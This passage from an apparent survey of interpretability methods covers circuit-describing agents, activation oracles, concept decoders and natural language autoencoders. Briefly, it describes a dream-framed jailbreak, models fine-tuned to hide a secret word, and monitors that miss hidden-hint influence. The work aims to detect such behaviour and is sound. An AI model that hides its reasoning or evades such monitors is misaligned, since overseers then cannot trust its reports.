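Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the small transformers but was by far the worst here. It often treated logit lens results and attention positions as proof that a component affects the answer. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but they show that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to real ones.

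This case also includes the clearest example of an agent benefiting from being able to choose its experiments. One head in layer 16 attends mainly to the third number, and Claude first guessed that it was the main route for that number. Deleting the head did not change accuracy, which refuted the guess. Claude then proposed that the head was a backup and deleted it together with two other heads that carry the same number. This lowered accuracy much more than deleting only the other two. A procedure that only deletes one component at a time would have missed this head, as it would miss the redundant neurons in the "an" group that Shilov and colleagues found.

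### Does autonomy help?

Both findings can be true, despite their apparent conflict, because the studies remove different things. The single-pass baseline of Haklay and colleagues still receives the results of interventions, but it can't choose the interventions or follow them up. When Khan and colleagues remove the testing stage, the agent gets no interventions at all. The first study therefore suggests that choosing the experiments doesn't help much, while the second shows that having some experimental results does.

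Other differences make the results hard to combine:

| | Haklay and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Six well-known circuits in ordinary models | 84 circuits in small transformers built from programs, plus the Llama case |
| Correct answers | Descriptions from published studies | Descriptions based on the programs |
| How judges score a description | Match it to one of two to seven groups | Compare it with the description of that component |
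| How the agent experiments | Calls four ready-made tools | Writes its own code, with optional helper functions |

The second study's stricter scoring is better at detecting small improvements in a description, but its circuits are simpler than most in ordinary models, and writing code causes failures that ready-made tools would avoid. Neither study compared an agent with a single-pass system given a good fixed set of interventions on circuits with known answers. That comparison would isolate the benefit of letting the agent choose its own interventions.

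For now, the evidence favours requiring an intervention for every component and letting the agent choose follow-up tests when the first result is surprising. Giving the agent better evidence may matter as much as improving the agent itself. In one experiment in *Pando* (2026), Claude Code spent about 25 hours trying 78 versions of an interpretability agent. Replacing ordinary gradients with RelP attributions improved the agent about as much as all the later changes combined, and most of the gains were within the margin of error.

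Cost is another reason not to use agents everywhere. HyVE cost between $0.21 and $0.91 per component with the commercial models, while Patel and colleagues' pipeline cost roughly a tenth of a cent per feature. At HyVE's rates, describing the 257 neurons in Llama's Dallas circuit would cost between about $50 and $230. Neither study tested its agent on individual neurons, only on heads and whole MLP blocks.

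### Agents for single features

Other agents work at a finer scale, but on one unit at a time rather than a circuit. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that starts with an ordinary one-shot description of a feature. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, measures the feature on all of them, and revises the description where it did badly. For one feature, the original description mentioned "knowledge and understanding" of technology, and the revisions added that the texts were in informal French.

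After up to four rounds, one of the revised descriptions ranked above the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando see this as a consistent improvement, but each original is compared with as many as four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revision would rank first about 80% of the time by chance. Gemini's and Claude's results are close to that rate, and GPT-4o mini's original did better than the revisions from any single round. If the revisions were very similar to each other, the original would win somewhat more often by chance. The ranking also uses the same seven measures that guide the revisions. The French example shows that experiments can correct a description, but these win rates don't show that they usually do.

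More capable agents design good experiments but can still misread the results. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual task by giving ten agents a concept, such as cats or Portuguese, and asking each to find the best match among 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Across 20 concepts, the best agent scored 92.9 out of 100 for choosing features that are active on the concept and not on similar texts, close to the 98.9 of reference features chosen by experts. But when the researchers amplified the chosen features to make the model express the concept, the best agent scored 31.5, compared with 57.8 for the reference features. An agent that chooses features by their activations can therefore miss those that most affect the output.

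When Claude Opus 5 looked for a "cat" feature, it found one that was strongly active on sentences about cats, then tested it on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". The feature was active on those too, so Claude correctly rejected it for detecting the letters "cat" rather than the animal. For Portuguese, Claude ran another sensible test, comparing the same sentence in three languages, but it submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81).

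## What can replace human-written descriptions as a training signal?

Most of the explainers described so far are general-purpose language models that follow instructions. Training a model specifically to write descriptions requires a target, but a newly found mechanism has no known correct description. Choi and colleagues used the simulation score as a substitute, and *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer to prefer descriptions with higher activation scores. But these rewards test whether a description captures what activates a component, not what the component does.

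Another approach is to train a model on questions whose answers a program can check. Steinhardt (2025), in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, recommends tasks that a model can do well only by learning something important about a network's internal structure. Examples include predicting the results of interventions and identifying neurons whose ablation turns a given behaviour on or off.

### Learning from captions

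In *Neurons to Words* (2025), Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger supplied the target descriptions themselves in their study of the first layer of a small vision network that recognises handwritten digits. They inspected the layer by hand, saw patterns such as lines and corners, and chose seven shapes. A program then drew 15,000 images containing one to four shapes each and captioned them, for example "Image with 3 shapes: 1 corner, 1 vertical, 1 checkerboard". The team also captioned 100 real digits by hand.

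Each image produces 1,568 activations in the layer. The researchers converted every activation to one of five letters, from "z" for zero to "v" for very high, and fine-tuned two language models to continue the string of letters with the caption. On new synthetic images, the better model, Mistral 7B, found 87% of the shapes, and 77% of the shapes it listed were correct.

This training can't reveal a concept that the captions leave out. Suppose the layer also separates thick strokes from thin ones, but no caption mentions thickness. A model that assigns more probability to mentioning thickness assigns less to the correct caption, so it does worse in training. The captions also describe the images rather than the neurons, so a model could learn to report an ellipse from several neurons that each detect a short piece of curve, even if no neuron in the layer detects ellipses.

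The team tested the larger model, Mixtral 8x7B, on "curves", a word that no caption contained. For a 0, it counted two curves and cited the ellipse. For a 6, it counted six, although the question allowed at most five, and cited a horizontal line and two diagonals. Puglisi and colleagues think the model combined its training with its existing knowledge of geometry. That seems right, but it means the answers came from shapes on the original list, so they don't show that the model found anything new in the layer.

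### Predicting the text that follows

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) replaces captions with ordinary web text. An encoder reduces activations to a short list of concepts, and a decoder must make predictions from that list alone.

For each training example, they take 48 tokens of text and split them into three equal parts. Llama 3.1 8B reads the first two parts. The encoder receives the model's layer 15 activations for the middle part, and the decoder has to predict the last part. For the activation $a$ at each token, the encoder computes

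$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b$ give a score to each of 32,768 learned directions, which the team calls concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the others to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{emb}}$ then turns these 16 scores into a vector that the decoder can read. The decoder is a copy of Llama with a small number of extra trainable weights. If $s_t$ is token $t$ of the last part, training minimises

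$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\left(s_t \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{t-1},\, a'_1, \ldots, a'_{16}\right)$$

The encoder doesn't receive the question the decoder will have to answer, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions. Nearly a third of the concepts fell out of use during training on 72 million tokens, so the team added a second loss term that pulls the directions of unused concepts towards the current activations. This kept over 90% of the concepts in use.

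In a second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumes about a user, such as the user's marital status. They took the target answers from Llama's own behaviour, and used a dialogue for training only if Llama's replies to several questions about the user were consistent.

The decoder then did fairly well on questions unlike these. In one test, prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder identified the harmful action 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama, stayed below 30%. In another, Llama was asked for a large prime number and given the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When questioned afterwards, Llama tended to make up a clever trick, whereas the decoder was more likely to mention the shortcut. The decoder did best here without the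 16-concept limit, so the short list leaves out some useful information. Because the shortcut was written in the prompt, the decoder could have recovered that text from the activations without detecting that Llama used it.

Readers can check the decoder's surprising answers against the list of concepts. For example, Llama often wrongly ranks 9.11 above 9.9. When asked which non-numerical concepts Llama was representing, the decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the error, which is causal evidence that date concepts contribute to it.

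Another example is less convincing. The decoder attributed about half of Llama's refusals of harmful requests to concern about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts. But that description starts with "tokens like '.'", so the concept may be active on many prompts unrelated to the law.

Training never checks such descriptions. Each concept is a direction, which the older pipeline of Choi and colleagues then describes, and the decoder would predict equally well if every description were wrong. When the question was whether Llama assumed that a user was male, the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

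The objective also rewards predicting how a web page continues, which may differ from how Llama would continue it. The decoder can therefore benefit from information in the activations that Llama doesn't use. Huang and colleagues trained the decoder to match Llama's own predictions instead, but the results were slightly worse. More data may not help much either, because the quality of the concepts began to level off after about 100 million tokens.

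### Questions with known answers

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes training one on about a million examples for which the source text provides the answer. Some are questions about hidden instructions the model received, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" Others are yes/no questions from existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, more than half of the total, the oracle must produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. These examples require no labels, so any text can supply more of them.

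The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation vector $v$. After the second layer, a program changes the placeholder's own vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is a vector's length. This rescales every activation to the length of $h$, so activations from different layers have a similar effect. It also discards the original length, which means that the oracle can't distinguish two activations that point in the same direction but differ in strength.

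To test whether these skills extend to facts that appear nowhere in the text, the researchers used 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had trained only on the original Gemma, yet it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) introduces a harder test. Researchers fine-tune a model on biographies of invented people, then give it only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva", and ask the oracle for that person's favourite food. On their version of this test, Karvonen and colleagues report about 14% accuracy with open models, up from 5% without oracle training. Accuracy with Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35%, but oracle training made no clear difference there. The open models answered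 over 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, so the oracles missed most of the facts the models had learned. But some of those facts may not have been in the activations, because the models' own accuracy fell to near chance when yes/no questions tested the same facts.

The main suspicion about oracles is that they reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested this with pairs of problems in which one version lacked necessary information. For example, one version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the other only its area. They gave the oracle activations for phrases that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions, such as "No, because it's a". The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases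 and never identified what was missing.

The oracle was also asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but this fell to about 5% when cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text were removed. So the oracle occasionally uses information beyond the text.

Better questions can improve the training signal. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning into two parts and write a question about the second. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but might be answerable from the model's activations on that part. The answer is known because the model has already written the second part. Replacing the older question set with this one raised the oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310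 on a benchmark where chance is 0. Further changes, including using activations from five layers instead of one, raised it to 0.435. The new oracle was also less vague, though it still often invented details.

Bauer and colleagues argue that some of the poor results come from how researchers read the answers. Their older oracle usually said "No", so its accuracy at detecting answers that flatter the user was 50%, no better than chance. But when they ranked cases by how strongly it leaned towards "Yes", it placed a flattering case above a non-flattering one 83% of the time. They also found that an oracle is more reliable when its answers agree. In the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten attempts agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of them.

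Other failures may be harder to fix. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. An oracle could fail to describe a concept that is present partly because the oracle is a copy of the model it examines. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...* reports that an oracle trained from a model that already has an unusual behaviour rarely identifies that behaviour.

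Evidence also suggests that oracles miss causes in particular. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then reran the questions without it to see whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activations, but monitors that read an oracle's text recovered little of it. However, the oracle received only a general request and might have done better if asked about the hint.

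### Predicting measured interventions

To learn about causes, an explainer can train on the results of experiments. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used activation patching to produce the answers. Take the prompt "Paris is the capital of", which a model completes with "France". A program replaces the activations for "Paris" in a quarter of the layers with an average of the activations for "Rome" from a matching prompt, then records whether the answer changes and what it becomes. The explainer receives the prompt $x$, the position $t$, the layers $\ell$ and the replacement vector $v$, and must write the result $r$. Training minimises

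$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(r \mid x, t, \ell, v)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over experiments. A correct answer might be that the output changes to "Italy". Nobody has to label anything, since the program measures every result.

In a second task, the program removes a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question, and the explainer predicts whether and how the answer changes. The team trained two explainers, one of them a copy of Qwen3 8B, on experiments with that model. The table shows how often each explainer predicted the entire result correctly.

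| Explainer | Patching | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training matters, because the untrained model is almost always wrong about itself. Li and colleagues argue that Qwen does better than Llama because a model has privileged access to its own internals. Part of the gap may instead arise because, in the hint task, a copy of Qwen could answer the question without the hint, and its answer would usually match the original's.

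Explainers also do better when their activations are similar to those of the model they describe. In another experiment, the team trained explainers to describe single sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B, using existing machine-written descriptions as the target. The older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9 out of 100 when it had to learn from scratch how to read the smaller model's vectors, but 74.1 when the team first trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

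This experiment also helps test whether trained explainers learn more than a lookup would provide, a question raised in *Retrieval is Enough* (2026). That paper proposes an alternative that needs no training, an agent that searches a database of stored activations and their source texts. For single features, the explainer of Li and colleagues scored 76.2, while copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. The explainer therefore does more than copy its nearest example, though an agent could make better use of the stored examples than copying does.

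Patching results measure causal effects, but predicting them correctly is far from explaining a circuit. The explainer could predict "Italy" by identifying that the new vector represents Rome, using the fact that Rome is in Italy, and learning which layers usually allow such a swap to work. None of this requires information about which neurons or heads carry the information. Each experiment also replaces whole vectors across many layers, so even a perfect explainer would not need to learn about individual components.

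Another worry is that a model trained to explain itself changes in the process, which could make its training answers out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied this on questions about what a model would do if part of its input were removed. They trained the model on explanations of its original behaviour and added a penalty for moving away from that behaviour:

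$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}(\text{original behaviour} \parallel \text{current behaviour})$$

The behaviour still shifted somewhat. Where the original and current models differed, the explanations matched the current model 63% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, even though all the training answers described the original. Without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the explanations fitted the original model better. The team also patched activations in the trained model. Changes that shifted its answers tended to shift its explanations in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. This is good evidence that the penalty ties a model's explanations to the computation behind its answers, at least for questions about its input.

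Researchers can also train a model to behave in a certain way for a known reason, so they have the correct explanation in advance. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to give particular weights to different attributes when making choices. The weights the models reported correlated with the weights they actually used, and training on accurate reports strengthened the correlation. These reports describe what influenced a decision but don't identify which parts of the network produced it.

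### What each objective rewards

The table compares these training objectives with the simulation score. The last column gives a false or empty description that could still earn full reward.

| Objective | What the explainer sees | What it must predict | Labels that remain | What could still earn full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match captions | All activations in one layer | The shapes in the image | Captions built from a list that people chose | A correct list of shapes that no neuron in the layer detects |
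| Simulation score | Texts with one component's activations marked | A description from which a simulator can predict activations | None for the component | The wrong one of two things that always occur together |
| Predictive concept decoder | 16 concepts per token, taken from whole activation vectors | The next part of the text, then Llama's assumptions about a user | Consistent answers from Llama, in the second stage only | Any names at all for the concepts |
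| Activation oracle | Whole activation vectors and a question | An answer known from the text | Labels on texts and machine-written questions | An answer based on reconstructed text that the model ignored |
| Intervention outcomes | The prompt, the place of the change and the new vector | Whether the output changes, and to what | None | A correct forecast that doesn't explain how the change happens |

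Natural language autoencoders, which learn to write text from which a second model can rebuild an activation, use yet another objective.

To describe a circuit, the explainer also needs to accept a chosen set of neurons as input. Predictive concept decoders and activation oracles read whole activation vectors, which mix the contributions of every earlier component. Someone could give the oracle the sum of the vectors that the chosen neurons write to the residual stream, but neurons with opposite effects would partly cancel, and the rescaling would hide how strongly the group was active. The patching explainer has the same problem because it also receives one vector for the whole change.

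The simulation score is easier to adapt because it needs only a number for each token. A program can calculate that number for a single neuron or for a group, as Arora and colleagues do in *ADAG*. But the score rewards a description of the group as a whole, not of how its neurons work together.

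## Does rebuilding an activation from text make the text true?

Most of the objectives so far check an explainer against something outside the activation, such as a caption, the next piece of text or the result of an experiment. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs only the activation. One model describes the activation in words, a second model tries to rebuild it from those words, and training rewards a close match. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method in May. Chalnev had independently developed a similar one two months earlier, in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026).

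An NLA reads the whole residual stream vector at one layer and one token position rather than starting from selected neurons, so its text leaves out much of what a mechanistic account needs, such as which components supplied which part of the vector. On the Dallas question, a description that mentioned Texas and a capital city wouldn't settle whether the model works out the state first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses.

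### From activation to text and back

The team calls the explainer the verbalizer and the second model the reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer is prompted to describe the activation $h$, which replaces a word in the prompt, much as with an activation oracle. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$. It takes the description $z$ as input, and a simple learned map turns its activation at the last token into a rebuilt activation $\hat h$.

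Plain copies fail at this because the verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. The team therefore gives both models a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the four or five features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. Opus has no access to the activation, so its lists are guesses based on the text.

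Further training then minimises the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(h)}\left[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor (AR) learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer (AV) learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with lower reconstruction errors more likely. This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. They stay readable because of the warm start and a penalty on drifting too far from it. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as the reconstruction improved.

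The team scales every activation to length 1. If the rebuilt activation also has length 1, the loss depends only on the angle between the two, as Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) show in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 = 2\left(1 - \cos(h, \hat h)\right)$$

A cosine similarity of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.2, and a perfect match gives 0. To judge whether 0.2 is good, researchers compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation $\bar h$. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

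$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Suppose $\bar h$ has length 0.6. The average squared distance from it is then $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$, and a loss of 0.2 gives an FVE of $1 - 0.2/0.64 = 0.69$. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The unexplained 20% to 40% of the variance could matter more than its size suggests, because FVE weights each direction by how much activations vary along it, not by how much it affects the output.

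There is little sign that the two models developed a private code. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its points or translating it into French lowered FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words ordinarily mean.

### More informative, but not more accurate

Training makes the descriptions more informative. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran five tests of whether a reader could use a description to recover known information that the activation should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little. On text classification, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A reader with the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests don't show that the descriptions contain any information beyond what is in the text.

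Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used a harder test on three smaller open models. They paired similar passages that imply different answers to the same question, much as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" give different answers to "Who lent the book?" A language model then chose between the two answers using only the NLA's description. Guessing gives the right answer a probability of 0.5. With descriptions from the warm start, the right answer's typical probability was between 0.60 and 0.67, depending on the model, and further training raised it to between 0.68 and 0.82.

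Rebuilding an activation from a description doesn't guarantee that the description is accurate. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives the example of a couplet about a rabbit. The NLA's description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to the text, which contained nothing similar. For the Claude models, the share of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat throughout training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports that for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the general theme were accurate, compared with 28% about named entities and 24% about details. Claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true.

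In smaller models, training made NLA claims less accurate. Zhang and Turner trained an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge its claims against the input text. The share of accurate claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end of training. Lek and colleagues examined the NLA that Anthropic had released for the same model and judged 93% of its claims about the input to be unsupported or contradicted. In their own training runs, an index combining such claims with writing faults rose with FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

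One likely reason is that the reconstructor is trained alongside the verbalizer and can adapt to its errors. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. If the verbalizer often does this, the reconstructor can learn to associate the chronicle's title with Korean court history in general. The invented detail then doesn't make the reconstruction worse, and may improve it.

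### Identifying without explaining

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than invented details. Suppose a description consists of two claims: that the activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim helps the reconstructor find the right activation, while the second is about the activation's role.

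If we replace the second claim with a false one, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only to the extent that the new words move the rebuilt vector. If the cosine similarity stays at 0.9, the loss stays at 0.2. The same is true of a version that leaves out the role. To tell the three versions apart, someone would have to alter the activation and see what the model does, since only the true version predicts this correctly.

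A high score shows that a text is enough to pick out an activation, and a text can do that without being true. But it doesn't follow that false claims about roles are common, or that training has no effect on them.

Šekrst and Geld find support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones, although both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reason that a score for truth would treat all false claims alike, so the reconstructor must be responding to closeness. That seems too strict, because a claim that names the wrong Korean chronicle is still right about the subject, and a measure of partial truth would therefore produce the same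 pattern. The deleted claims were also all about the input, so the experiment can't show how the reconstructor handles claims about roles.

The experiments by Zhang and Turner test the argument more directly, because they changed what the warm start taught. In the first, they ended every warm-start description with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but it disappeared within the first 100 of 780 reinforcement learning steps. In the second, they wrote a love of Carthage into the descriptions, and by the end only 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned Carthage. The verbalizer had only 150 tokens per description, so useless words left less room for useful ones. A claim that doesn't help the reconstruction is therefore unlikely to last long, at least when space is limited.

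But training removes claims for being useless, not for being false. In a third experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement in the warm start false. For a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century.

| | Normal warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
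| Accurate claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |

This result is the best evidence for the identification argument, and it goes further than the argument does. Šekrst and Geld treat the claims about the input as what identifies the activation, and they worry about the other claims in the text. Here, even the claims about the input were almost all false, yet the text still identified the activation nearly as well.

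Zhang and Turner suggest two explanations for how false text can still help rebuild an activation. First, even when told to lie, Claude usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and that may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An NLA whose warm start covered only the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow regular patterns. Given a passage about strength training, the NLA described a book about designing exercise programmes. There was no book, but the description still indicated that the passage was about exercise, which the reconstructor could use.

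The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes far more accurate claims with a lower FVE of 0.61, so text can score well without being this inaccurate, though FVE isn't strictly comparable between models. Still, an FVE of 0.68 or 0.70 is evidently very weak evidence that the text is true.

### Checking a description by intervention

Besides using the score, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues test descriptions by editing them. In one case, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the line break suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two rebuilt vectors to the model's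 activation. This steered the model to the new rhyme about half the time.

Adding a vector for "mouse" might make the word more likely whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus usually gave an even number. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, which made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did. Neither word names a number, so the vector wasn't just promoting a word from the edited text. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team couldn't reproduce it reliably through the public version of the model.

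Šekrst and Geld accept that these experiments show a causal link, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards. It could instead represent the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer, and the same steering would have the same effect. Adding a vector also shows only what the added content does, not that the model was using such content beforehand. For the couplet, the evidence of earlier use comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who had already found planned rhymes in an earlier Claude model by other means.

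Šekrst and Geld propose running this kind of test routinely. A researcher would edit a claim about the activation's role and see whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the researcher steers the model with the difference and compares the result with what the claim predicts. Researchers would report claims about roles separately from claims about the input, and mark the role claims as hypotheses until they pass. Šekrst and Geld also want each NLA's rate of false claims about the input published as a minimum estimate of its error rate on claims nobody can check. Treating that rate as a minimum is debatable, since an NLA could in principle be more accurate about the model than about the text. But the proposal as a whole is sensible, and the first step takes little compute because it needs only the reconstructor.

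### Rewarding text that narrows the possibilities

Lek and colleagues point out another weakness in the score, which is that the reconstructor has to output a single activation. Suppose an activation is one number, and ignore the scaling to length 1. One description fits activations of −1 and +1, which occur equally often. Another fits 0 half the time, and $-\sqrt 2$ and $+\sqrt 2$ a quarter of the time each. Both sets have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since $\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$ and $\tfrac12 \times 0 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$. The best single guess is therefore 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1. The two descriptions get the same reward, even though they narrow down the activation in quite different ways.

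The alternative that Lek's team developed, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and trains it to remove the noise. Suppose the real activation is 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has turned it into 0.7:

| Possible values under the description | Best guess without the noisy copy | Squared error | Best guess given the noisy copy | Squared error |
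|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | less than 0.001 |
| $-\sqrt 2$, 0 or $+\sqrt 2$ | 0 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Under the first description, a reading of 0.7 almost certainly comes from +1. Under the second, it could come from 0 or $\sqrt 2$, so the best guess lies in between. The first description, which is correct here, now gets the higher reward.

The amount of noise matters. With hardly any, the noisy copy gives the answer away and the description is unnecessary. With almost nothing but noise, only the average counts, as before. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels:

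$$R(h, z) = -\frac12 \int_{-8}^{8} \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\,\lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(x_\lambda, \lambda, z) \rVert^2 \, d\lambda$$

Here, $\epsilon$ is the noise, $x_\lambda$ is the noisy copy, $\hat\epsilon$ is the reconstructor's estimate of the noise, and $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Apart from a term that is the same for every description of $h$, this reward is a lower bound on $\log p(h \mid z)$, the log-probability of the activation given the description. The verbalizer therefore gets a higher reward for text that makes the real activation more probable.

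Lek and colleagues illustrate the gain with four equally likely directions: left, right, up and down. A description that leaves only left and right rules out half the possibilities, but the remaining two still average to zero, so the ordinary loss stays at 2. The new reward rises by about $\log 2$, or 0.69, the information gained by halving the options.

The team then trained NLAs both ways for three models:

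| Model | Training | Accuracy on text classification | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Writing faults per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ordinary | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Ordinary | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
| | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

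Flow-NLA produced a share of unsupported claims 9 to 17 percentage points lower than ordinary training did, with about the same classification accuracy. It did slightly worse for two of the three models on another test, in which a reader predicted whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most of the reduction in unsupported claims comes from avoiding an increase during training. Ordinary training raised their share above its level after the warm start, whereas Flow-NLA kept it near or below that level.

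It isn't clear why the new reward has this effect. A false claim that reliably accompanies certain activations narrows down the possible activations just as well as a true one, and Lek and colleagues warn that the reward may still favour unsupported wording. Flow-NLA also differs in other ways, such as scoring descriptions with a slowly changing average of recent reconstructors, which may account for some of the improvement. Even with Flow-NLA, most claims about the input are unsupported. Because the reward still depends only on the activation, a false claim about the activation's role can score as well as a true one.

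### What more training and more input can add

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests around questions that are hard to answer from the model's own reports. All the tests use Qwen3 8B.

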